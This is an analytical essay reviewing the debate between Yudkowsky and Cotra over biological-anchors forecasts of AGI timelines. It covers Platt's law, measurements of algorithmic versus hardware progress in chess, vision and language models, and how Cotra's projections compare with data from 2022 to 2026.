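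AI Impacts has collected a larger set of predictions, and Matthew Barnett, another participant, drew the thirty-year line across them. He judged that Platt's law held up well for something said half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a line fitted to the data would look quite different and would put Cotra's date more than thirty years away. According to Astral Codex Ten, Barnett then ran an ordinary regression, which supported Karnofsky. When he removed all predictions of dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the data fit Platt's law better and the median wait was 25 years. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, considered only the data since 1994 usable, and the median wait in that data was about 35 years.

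Astral Codex Ten suggests two weaker versions of the law. The first, that the average predicted date gets about a year later each year, looks roughly true from 1960 to the present but not obviously true since 1980. The second, that forecasts average about thirty years ahead, is roughly right but a weak objection, since any set of forecasts has some average.

The law also can't support Yudkowsky's belief that AGI would come before 2050. The old forecasts whose dates had passed, such as Simon's and Yudkowsky's own, had failed because AI took longer than predicted, so a reader who expected Cotra to repeat their mistake would expect AGI after 2052. Karnofsky instead wrote that if AI arrives when he expects, around 2060, then "a few decades" has been a sensible answer for a long time. He thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive beside the usual assumption that human-level AI was nowhere near,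 even if Moravec had meant 2010 to 2020, as Yudkowsky claimed. That is generous for a miss of forty years or more, but the praise is easier to accept if Moravec meant around 2028 to 2038, which his book supports.

Shimi thought Platt's law was the least important part of the essay, and correctly pointed out that the other arguments would stand without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought it mattered as evidence that habit had guided Cotra's choice of numbers. The suspicion was worth raising, but testing it requires examining the numbers, and Cotra had explained why she chose hers.

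### Whether doubt should move a forecast

Humbali argues that Eliezer might be wrong and should therefore move towards Open Philanthropy's forecast. Cotra's distribution seems to have higher entropy than Eliezer's, meaning that it spreads its probability over more years. Humbali thinks that doubt about one's own model should always push a forecast towards higher entropy, and so towards a later date.

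Yudkowsky answered with an example of a far wider distribution. Someone whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away, perhaps because humans have already gone at least that long without building it, would be about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident. A wider distribution can therefore imply great confidence about the years that people care about.

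Yudkowsky left readers to find the general flaw as an exercise, and several did. Some pointed out that a probability distribution already expresses its owner's doubts, so repeating "I might be wrong" adds no information. Others wrote that someone who finds a mistake in a model should return to what they believed before using it, which need not be the most spread-out distribution. One commenter noted that Cotra gave little probability to the next few years, so moving some there from around 2050 would make the distribution both more spread out and earlier.

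This argument succeeds, but Yudkowsky chose a weak opponent for it, and he said that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali. A better reason to change your estimate is that informed people who disagree with you may have noticed something you missed. In ordinary forecasting contests, the average of many people's forecasts usually beats most of the individuals. Yudkowsky answered that he is swayed by arguments and that other people's opinions aren't arguments, which is reasonable when he has examined the reasoning and rejected it. But his character makes two statements that are hard to reconcile. He tells Open Philanthropy that he is too old and tired to read another such report in full detail, and later tells Humbali that the report did not change his estimate at all.

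Karnofsky conceded the main point, writing that someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find no argument in Cotra's report for changing their mind. He valued the report mainly as a correction to the common feeling that transformative AI is too remote to think about.

### Compared with what?

Paul Christiano objected to the phrase "never works" in the subtitle. He agreed that a critic may think a better method exists without being able to describe it, but he argued that "never works" is a claim about past performance and means little without a comparison. He asked, "What's the alternative you are comparing to?" Past forecasts that resembled biological anchors seemed to him to have done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and he judged Moravec's 1988 view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's own view ten years later.

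Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, defended the essay. He replied that good forecasters often can't explain their whole method, and that people can learn a lot from hearing that a method is broken. The second point holds for Yudkowsky's logical criticisms of Cotra's reasoning, which didn't need a rival forecast. But Christiano was right about the history. Other forecasts from those decades include Simon's date of 1985, Yudkowsky's of 2020, and McCarthy's estimate of 5 to 500 years, which was hard to prove wrong but too wide to help anyone plan. Moravec's dates from 1988 onwards, apart from his stray remark about 2020, had not yet failed.

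Instead of a forecast, Yudkowsky recommended that people expect no more than two years' warning of AGI and adopt policies that would work with so little notice. Kokotajlo agreed about the warning but said people still need probabilities to decide, for example, whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start. A student who expects AGI in two years will make different choices from one who expects it in thirty.

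Shimi replied that Yudkowsky did not object to probability distributions as such. In Shimi's interpretation, a useful forecast requires knowing how computation turns into AGI, and anyone who knows that practically knows how to build it, which is why Yudkowsky expected good information only a couple of years before AGI. But the argument treats partial knowledge as no knowledge. By 2020 researchers knew how computation improved a language model's predictions, and that was enough to rule out some answers even though they didn't know how good the predictions had to be for AGI.

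A reader of Karnofsky's reply pointed out that it may be reasonable to demand strong evidence before believing that AI will come soon, but people who wait for that evidence before acting may have no time to prepare. Karnofsky agreed. His median forecast was around 2060, but he said that he often acted as though AI were only ten to fifteen years away, which brought his conduct much closer to Yudkowsky's than his forecast was. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2022 that funders had less need to choose between short and long timelines, because they had enough money for any promising safety research, whether it would pay off in five years or in thirty.

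### Knowledge only grows

Yudkowsky's most important argument is that the method's error runs toward forecasting AGI too late. In the dialogue, the stranger of 2006 estimates that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky recalled thinking at the time that the number was ridiculously large. He hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would replace evolutionary search, but he expected researchers to find something that needed less computation than a method whose main attraction was that its users didn't need to understand anything about minds.

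He applied the same reasoning to Cotra. By his account, her default route took about ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a model with 300 trillion parameters. He argued that researchers would look for a faster and cheaper route, and that thirty years was long enough for several big changes of technique. As an example he mentioned mixture-of-experts models, in which engineers train smaller networks in pieces and combine them, though he didn't expect that particular idea to go far.

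Cotra's model already assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky answered that this meant doing the same thing with less computation. He said the builders of AGI would do something different, which would use computation in a way her formula didn't describe. He also challenged his opponents to reproduce recent achievements using old algorithms and a modest amount of extra computing power.

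Karnofsky thought this overstated how soon a different technique would take over. Deep learning had produced most of the advances in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading candidate throughout the field's history, though they went in and out of fashion. Techniques may have changed more often before 2012 because none of them was working very well. He thought a new technique was quite possible by the time AI transformed the economy, but he wouldn't bet on one being dominant by 2040.

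He also denied that Cotra had assumed AGI would come from deep learning as people practised it in 2020. She had written that by the time one route is affordable, somebody may well have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already made the same case for sceptics. He conceded there that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through one gigantic training run on the longest and hardest tasks. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money and generating data, until some combination of them automated enough research to be transformative. He still thought that an estimate of when the brute-force route becomes affordable helps to limit the plausible dates:

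| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he could sympathize with | Highest he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third | 90% |

He gave the 2060 figure because he thought that by then a project could afford the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by that year. On most subjects he would call this a 60 to 65% chance, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof.

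### Can an estimate be uninformative and also too late?

If Karnofsky was right, Cotra's date was a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky rejected this because it assumes that her route would work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a model with GPT's design to level off long before scaling it to brain size made it intelligent. The Open Philanthropy character in his own dialogue says that two of his criticisms conflict and asks Eliezer to choose one. If the route would work, Cotra's date is a soft upper bound, and new ideas will make it too late. If the route might fail, or need much more computing power than she allowed, her date isn't a bound, but nobody can know in advance that it is too late.

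Yudkowsky admitted that "there's some justice to that" and separated his claim into two. He said that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that his own model suggests an earlier date than Cotra's. These claims are consistent, but the second rests entirely on a model he hadn't published, so readers couldn't check it as they could Cotra's numbers. He said that he had never forced himself to name a median year, and admitted only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

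His argument from growing knowledge can be made precise. Suppose people know several ways to build AGI, which would take R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on of computation. A project will use the cheapest, so the requirement is

R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …).

A new discovery either adds a method to the list or reduces the computation an existing method needs, so it can't raise the minimum. If at least one method on the list would work, the computation it needs is an upper limit on what AGI will take, and that limit can only fall. Karnofsky's reading relies on this, so Yudkowsky's argument supports the soft upper bound whenever the method used for the estimate would work. A method that wouldn't work counts as needing infinite computation and drops out of the list.

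This also answers a challenge from the Open Philanthropy character, who asks why Moravec's estimate wasn't too high if estimates always are. AI turned out to need far more computation than Moravec had allowed. But he had estimated how fast a finished mind would run, without any known method of producing one, so the rule that computing requirements fall did not apply to his estimate. The rule applies best to evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence, though Cotra's figure for evolution leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. It applies to her brain-sized networks only as far as one trusts that they would learn.

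The forecast depends heavily on how much someone trusts Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something needing less computing power, would be enough, and a 50% chance that a project could afford what it needed by 2052. If a sceptic accepts the rest of her model but lowers the 80% to 30%, the chance by 2052 falls to about 19%. A sceptic who still expects AGI before 2050 has to base most of that confidence on methods that nobody has invented yet.

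Yudkowsky expected such methods because he counted two changes of technique since Moravec's book, first from programs that search through possible moves to statistical learning, and then to training enormous networks. At that rate, a few more changes by 2050 would be unsurprising. But this is an estimate of how quickly knowledge grows, and he had argued that nobody could plot that growth.

He came close to drawing it himself. He suggested that readers who insisted on biology imagine a scale running from the computation evolution used down to that of a single brain. In 1960, he wrote, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, at 10^43 operations. By 2021 gradient descent had cut this by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected it to fall further. Over about sixty years, that is a halving every 1.8 years, only slightly faster than the two to three years that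 Cotra assumed.

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how far the computing power required would fall. Cotra capped the total reduction, while Yudkowsky saw no reason for the fall to stop before it reached the level of one brain. He also expected it to come in jumps and warned against using the scale to calculate a date. A commenter correctly replied that Cotra's model already covered both ends of the scale, but her caps limited how far any one hypothesis could move along it.

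The soft upper bound also has a limit that Karnofsky's table obscures. The cost of one method can show that AGI will probably be affordable by a certain date, but not that it will be unaffordable before then, because someone may find a cheaper method. Karnofsky's highest acceptable figure for 2036, 50%, therefore rests on his judgement that too many uncertain things would have to go right in fifteen years and that there was no particular reason to expect a new technique so soon. These are reasonable considerations, but the bound doesn't support them.

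Karnofsky had also called Cotra's method the best available way to make a "best guess estimate", which is different from setting a bound. If her date were only an upper bound, his own median should have been earlier than hers, but it was about ten years later. He and Cotra could explain this by delays her model left out, which might come from data, training environments or regulation. She thought these delays roughly cancelled the possibility of a route needing less computing power, so she treated her result as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against that step. A known method already limits how late AGI is likely to be, while a surprise could make it much earlier, so Cotra should have given more probability to the early years. According to Astral Codex Ten, her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving by what is, in 2026, the median date forecast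 by people in the field.

The retrospective also credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument for a date before 2050. Either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or it wouldn't and researchers would find something better in the meantime. The argument omits a third possibility, which Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rule out, that deep learning stalls and the next idea takes until after 2050. In 2021 it was reasonable to think the first two together were more likely than the third. But saying how much more likely would have required estimating what scaling could still achieve and how often new techniques appear.

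## How much of the progress came from hardware and how much from ideas

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two to three years. If so, an old method running on a somewhat larger computer should match a new one. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* applies this to GPT-2 and AlphaGo. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, two years after the transformer, so engineers using an older kind of network, and no other technique invented after 2017, should be able to match it with about twice the training compute. Methods from 2006 should reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. For the whole period from 2006 to 2021, the rate gives a factor of about fifty, so methods that predate deep learning should match any of its results with about fifty times the compute.

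### Repeating GPT-2 and AlphaGo with older methods

Yudkowsky is almost certainly right about Go. In 2006 the best programs had just begun to judge positions by playing out many random games from them. AlphaGo also searched this way, but it used trained networks to guide the search. One reader commenting on Christiano's 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gave the example of KataGo, which also uses a trained network. Running on a single processor core and considering one continuation per move, it holds a strong amateur rank on an online Go server. The reader said that older programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The comparison leaves out the large amount of computation used to train KataGo's network. But Go programmers in 2006 had no good way to use computation in advance, so sixteen times as much would not have helped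 them enough.

The factor of two for GPT-2 also looks too low. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less training compute. Cotra's rate would have given a factor of two or three over those three years.

Cotra replied in the comments that her numbers did not assume that techniques would stay fixed. To define how hard a task was in a given year, she imagined a team about the size of AlphaGo's starting work on it that year, with unlimited money and two to five years to finish. The difficulty is the price of the team's best plan, and the compute requirement is the part of that price spent on computation. She admitted that the definition was convoluted, but she had not found a better one after about ten hours of thought. She believed that such a team could have reached GPT's level a couple of years earlier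 with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more.

Under this definition, the 2006 team may invent things. It could have trained deep networks at sizes nobody else could afford and found out which ones worked, much as Cireşan and Schmidhuber's group did with graphics cards in 2010. This gives Cotra an answer to the challenge, but it makes her claim very hard to test, because nobody can go back to 2006, give a team unlimited money and see what it builds. The definition also makes the need for new ideas less obvious, because much of it is counted as part of the two to five years of research.

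Another commenter guessed that Cotra would call her halving time an average, with much faster progress on some tasks and slower progress on others. This is reasonable, since Yudkowsky had picked two of the decade's most celebrated breakthroughs, which people celebrated because the old methods had done so badly. A fairer test has to measure progress on tasks chosen without regard to how surprising that progress was.

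### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual method is to fix a level of performance and record how much computation each generation of algorithms needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition with six leading models from 2012 to 2019, starting with AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. They trained each model until it matched AlexNet's original accuracy and counted the operations. AlexNet needed 44 times as many as EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, and the six results fit a trend in which the number of operations needed halved every sixteen months.

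They estimate that Moore's law would have cut the cost of training AlexNet only elevenfold over the same seven years, so ideas reduced it more than cheaper chips did. But by 2019 few people wanted a model like AlexNet, and companies were spending far more on much larger models. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, thousands of times more than the gain from either ideas or cheaper chips.

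Other kinds of software have improved as steadily. Hernandez and Brown cite commercial programs for mixed-integer programming, a mathematical method used for problems such as scheduling airline crews. On the same hardware, the time these programs took to solve a standard set of problems halved every thirteen months from 1996 to 2017, making them nearly 700,000 times faster overall.

Katja Grace, who later ran AI Impacts, made a broader survey in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She covered logic puzzles, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling problems and machine learning. The data were noisy, but she concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Christiano thought her results fit a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra used his summary but did not examine the study in detail,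 according to a passage of her report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The survey predates most of the deep-learning boom, and its measurements are hard to convert into computation saved on a fixed task.

All these figures depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with little computing power. Later work found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

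### The chess experiments

Chess has an unusually long record of programs playing under similar conditions, and its Elo ratings measure strength on one scale. A player rated 400 points above another scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In July 2021 Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that only helps on bigger computers. He proposed two matches. In one, a modern program plays an old champion on the champion's original hardware, and the experimenter cuts the modern program's computation until the two are equally strong. In the other, both programs play on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old program's computation until they are equally strong.

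A researcher called Hippke had already done similar tests, which Christiano later used in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay to compare Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a much newer program. He left out the latest versions, which contain neural networks, to count only the computation used during play. A competitor could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation than Fritz by using modern software, or for well over 1,000 times less money by using modern hardware, so hardware mattered much more at that level.

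The answer reverses if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015. An old program cannot reach that level on any plausible computer, so software seems to account for nearly all of the progress. Each doubling of computation adds less as a program gets stronger. Hippke put the gain from a doubling at about 300 Elo points when the computation is tiny and about 30 points roughly ten doublings later. Programs usually run in between, where a doubling adds about 70 points. Closing a 300-point gap therefore takes about twenty times the computation at 70 points per doubling, but about a thousand times at 30.

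Hippke also tried the match in the other direction, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so the match could not show how much extra computation Rebel needed. Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times the computation to play as well as the 2021 one. A good desktop processor examined 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, about eight times as many. Eight times the computation closed 189 points of the rating gap between the two versions. The full gap was 379 points when the ratings came from games against many programs and 631 when they came only from games against other versions of Stockfish, so hardware explains 30 to 50% of the gain and software the rest. Hippke tested only games of thirty seconds or less.

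At this modern level, software cut the computing needed by a factor of 32 in eight years, halving it about every nineteen months. At the 1995 level, software cut it by a factor of 50 in about twenty years, halving it every three and a half years. Stockfish's developers worked on making it stronger on the machines of their time, and nobody had much reason to improve play on a 1995 computer.

Charlie Steiner put the pattern into a formula, ignoring all the constants. Suppose a program's rating R depends on its computation C and on the time t that programmers have had to improve it:

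R = ln(ln C) + t.

If computation grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, the rating becomes ln t + t and rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and shrinks every year, while the 1 comes from software and stays the same, so hardware contributes more at first and software contributes more later. Steiner concluded that a rapid fall in the price of computation doesn't prove that hardware drives progress, because chess programs turn exponential growth in computation into much slower growth in strength.

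Chess may still be a poor guide to AI. One of Christiano's readers argued that chess has a long and consistent record because it lacked breakthroughs. Programmers made progress through many small tricks that work only in chess, while on other problems a single paper can cut the computation needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano replied to a similar worry about neural networks that if doubling research effort roughly doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar in AI. A forecaster who follows him assumes that AI has no more to gain from a single idea than chess had.

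### Who gets the credit?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, put a version of Yudkowsky's question to defenders of the hardware view. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo with a reasonable advantage in compute, whether support vector machines could match the best image recognition, and whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that mostly rephrased what users typed, could ever compete with GPT-3.

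Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on AI alignment, answered that each algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and that the gains fall off steeply beyond it. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one usually does only somewhat better, and its main advantage is that its range extends much further. Xu cited Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers as an example. He also gave an example about Go, but admitted that he had no idea whether it was true.

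Invented numbers make the dispute easier to see. Suppose an old algorithm scores 2,000 points with 10^20 FLOP and gains nothing from any more. A new algorithm does slightly better at that scale and keeps improving:

| | 10^20 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| New algorithm | 2,100 | 2,500 |

The field moves from the top left to the bottom right and gains 500 points. The new algorithm alone would have gained 100, and the bigger computer alone nothing. The other 400 needed both. Xu counts them as hardware progress, since each algorithm turns compute into performance at a similar rate within its range. Yudkowsky and Kosoy can equally well credit the new algorithm, since the extra compute was useless without it. Arithmetic can't settle which description is right, just as it can't settle whether length or width contributes more to a rectangle's area.

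The choice does matter for forecasting. Kosoy took Xu to be claiming that researchers always find a good algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after it becomes available, and that performance rises smoothly with compute across all these algorithms. She doubted the second part because she saw no reason why very different algorithms should lie on one curve. She also saw a problem for Cotra's brain-sized networks. If the algorithms of 2020 stopped improving before reaching that size, no extra compute could make them match a later algorithm, and it would make no sense to state AGI's requirement in FLOP for 2020 methods. Xu conceded that such an estimate might go wrong in the same way as an estimate of how many watts AGI would need with 1950 technology.

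Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware differently. He thought progress in AI depended on compute, researchers' labour and time, and that a good forecast should use all three. Compute deserved "pride of place" because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while labour had grown by only a few. More compute helps directly, lets researchers run more experiments, and makes it attractive to use algorithms that would be useless on small machines. In his view, Yudkowsky's essay conflated the claim that hardware is not the only cause of progress with the claim that it is not a major one.

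Kosoy objected to comparing compute with labour, because labour determines how fast algorithms improve, and a field with a constant number of researchers still accumulates ideas every year. Shulman agreed that if compute and labour always rose together, nobody could tell which contributed more. But he pointed to shocks that might separate their effects, such as the point in the mid-2000s when smaller transistors stopped making chips much faster, and the later arrival of graphics cards that scientists could program. He also cited Tamay Besiroglu's comparison of how well compute and labour predicted results in individual papers and subfields. Overall, Shulman thought hardware had contributed more, particularly if forecasters credit it with the software that people wrote to exploit it.

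His conclusion depends heavily on that last condition, because it credits the 400 disputed points to hardware. This is sensible if someone would have found the new algorithm soon after the computers arrived. Shulman observed that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, which suggests that researchers adapt to the machines they have. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats old chess programs even with equal resources, until you go back to computers with too little memory to load it. He thought software could still change the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and much less predictably.

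### Estimates for language models

Recent measurements show faster algorithmic progress in language models than in image recognition or chess. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective uses Epoch AI's estimate of about threefold a year, which means the compute needed for a given performance halves every seven or eight months. Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three years. By December 2025, the estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. Changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can move them by nearly a factor of ten. The article also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data.

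MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher numbers, but it measures catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the reduction in the computing power needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, while frontier progress is how much more the leading developers get from their largest training runs. One way of averaging the researcher's trend lines gives a 60-fold gain a year, and the median is 16-fold. The researcher expected a gain of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

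| What researchers measured | Period | Gain from software | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at the 1995 champion's strength | About 20 years | 50-fold | 3.5 years |
| Chess at the strength of a leading 2021 program | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 19 months |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 16 months |
| Language models, the usual estimate | Recent years | 3-fold a year | 7 to 8 months |
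| Language models, catch-up only | Recent years | 16- to 60-fold a year | 2 to 3 months |

Forecasts of the first AGI should not use the catch-up rate. Developers who follow the leaders can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which saves a lot of computation only because someone has already trained the larger model. The first AGI will have no such model to copy. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon other companies could build their own.

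### Do the ideas themselves depend on compute?

*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from Neil Thompson's research group MIT FutureTech, tests something close to Xu's idea by measuring how much individual algorithmic innovations help at different scales. Most of the innovations tested give a small efficiency gain that stays the same at every scale. Together, these account for less than a tenfold gain and less than 10% of the total improvement. Most of the last decade's gains in training efficiency came from a few innovations that help more as compute grows, chiefly the move from LSTMs to transformers.

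Such an innovation can look like a steady stream of new ideas. Suppose, with invented exponents, that an old network's loss falls as C^−0.04 and a new network's as C^−0.05, and that they perform equally at some amount of compute C*. To match a new network trained with C, the old one needs

(C/C*)^0.25 times as much compute.

At 10,000 times C* the advantage is tenfold, and at 100 million times C* it is a hundredfold. Someone who measured efficiency each year while companies scaled up would record continual algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since its invention. Yudkowsky's challenge would also have a different answer for each model, because an old network needs more extra compute to match GPT-3 than to match GPT-2.

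Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed the research literature and reached a similar result. Advances that help at small scale gave about a 3.5-fold gain, while those that help only at large scale gave 10- to 50-fold or more. The survey also reported that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The transformer only partly fits this claim. Its inventors trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics cards, a modest amount of computing for Google in 2017. But in 2007 only the world's largest supercomputers could have matched the speed of those cards, so Moravec's argument that researchers find good methods once they have fast machines applies even to the transformer.

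These findings favour Shulman's view of the past over Yudkowsky's, although larger machines would have brought far less progress without the idea of the transformer. They also undermine a simplification in Cotra's model, which multiplies physical compute by algorithmic progress as if the two grew independently. If most efficiency gains appear only as training runs get bigger, a slowdown in spending on chips would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

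Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same findings to a possible software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research by improving algorithms without more chips. If the best ideas need large experiments, a fixed number of chips would limit how fast AI systems could find them, no matter how many systems were doing the research. All the measurements so far come from research done by humans, who often learn what works by trying it. Yudkowsky expects a much better researcher to need fewer trials, and experiments on past algorithms can't test that.

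## 2022–2026: how the numbers in the biological anchors report held up

By 2025 forecasters had five years of data on the three trends behind Cotra's forecast: spending on the largest training run, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put measurements from Epoch AI into a model that Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had developed from hers. In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work and concluded that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

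### Spending, prices and algorithms

The growth figures below are yearly multiples, so 1.4 means 40% more each year.

| Quantity | What Cotra assumed | What Epoch AI's data show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4 | About 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | No separate figure | 1.4 |
| Physical compute | 1.9 after 2025 | 3.6 (Alexander) or 4 to 5 (Crox) |
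| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 after 2025 | 10.7 (Alexander) or about 12 (Crox) |

Hardware prices fell only a little faster than Cotra expected. Her spending forecast started too high and then grew too slowly. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. By her estimate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, GPT-3 cost about $3 million, so spending had to more than triple every year to reach that. The discussion under Crox's article cites an estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. After 2025, she expected growth to slow sharply, but there is no sign that it has. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling every year.

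Those totals also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't show the cost of a single run. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If Anthropic gave one run the same share of its current annual spending, the run would cost about $2.3 billion, compared with the $1.4 billion that Cotra's trend gives for 2026.

Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop when runs reach about nine months, probably around 2027, because a longer run would lose more from missing newer chips and algorithms than it gained. Alexander lists the length of runs among the things that Cotra and Davidson ignored. The omission matters less than it seems for Cotra, because she multiplied the dollars spent on a run by the computation each dollar buys. A run that lasts twice as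 long costs about twice as much, so her spending figure already covers it.

Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed a rate that would have improved algorithms about fourfold between 2020 and 2025. They improved threefold a year, or 243-fold over the period, which is about sixty times the gain she assumed.

Alexander gives 3.6 both as the yearly growth factor that Cotra and Davidson expected for effective compute and as the one Epoch AI measured for physical compute. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year. Cotra's own trends after 2025 give the same figure, since yearly factors of 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.32 for algorithms multiply to about 2.5. Her model reaches 3.6 only as an average over the 2020s, because spending had to climb so steeply to reach $1 billion. Her forecast for the years after 2025 was therefore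 further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

### Closing the twelve-order gap again

The gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model that needs 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, closing that gap takes just under 12 years.

| Growth in effective compute | Times per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
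|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Alexander's figure for what Cotra expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with measured physical compute | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| The same, with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Alexander's measured figure | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Crox's measured figure | 12 | 11 | 2031 |

To make the two middle calculations, I split the 3.6 into 2.8 for physical compute and 1.3 for algorithms and replaced one of them.

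Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward by nine years, compared with four years for correcting only the physical compute. Alexander is therefore right that fixing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have put her forecast close to today's forecasts.

Faster growth also makes the biological estimates matter less. A thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by more than five years if growth is 3.6 times a year, but by less than three if it is 10.7 times a year. Cotra's medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon networks are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about thirteen years of growth at the slower rate and seven at the faster one.

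About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for chip prices and algorithmic progress. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. Someone unsure whether algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 or 3 each year would have had to allow for any date from 2033 to 2042, even with the computing requirement fixed at 10^35 FLOP.

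The 2032 date assumes that growth continues at the same pace until then. The last training run would need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP of physical compute. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP, and training data at around 10^30. He also thinks each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to keep up the current pace after about 2030.

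### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that his 2023 model gives an earlier forecast because it counts the work AI systems do on AI research before they can do all of it. In the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, he asks how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do them all. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. He estimated the total requirement by Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

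In the model, software improves as research effort grows. Davidson assumed that each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of performance. Crox kept that figure but had effort grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to match the measured threefold gain, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Davidson had assumed that effort grew by 18% a year plus population growth.

Crox also lowered the amount of computation that AGI needs. Davidson had put it at 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 on the same scale, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model has a gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, which led Crox to a requirement of 2 × 10^32. The two changes have similar effects:

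| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| With measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| With the lower requirement only | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

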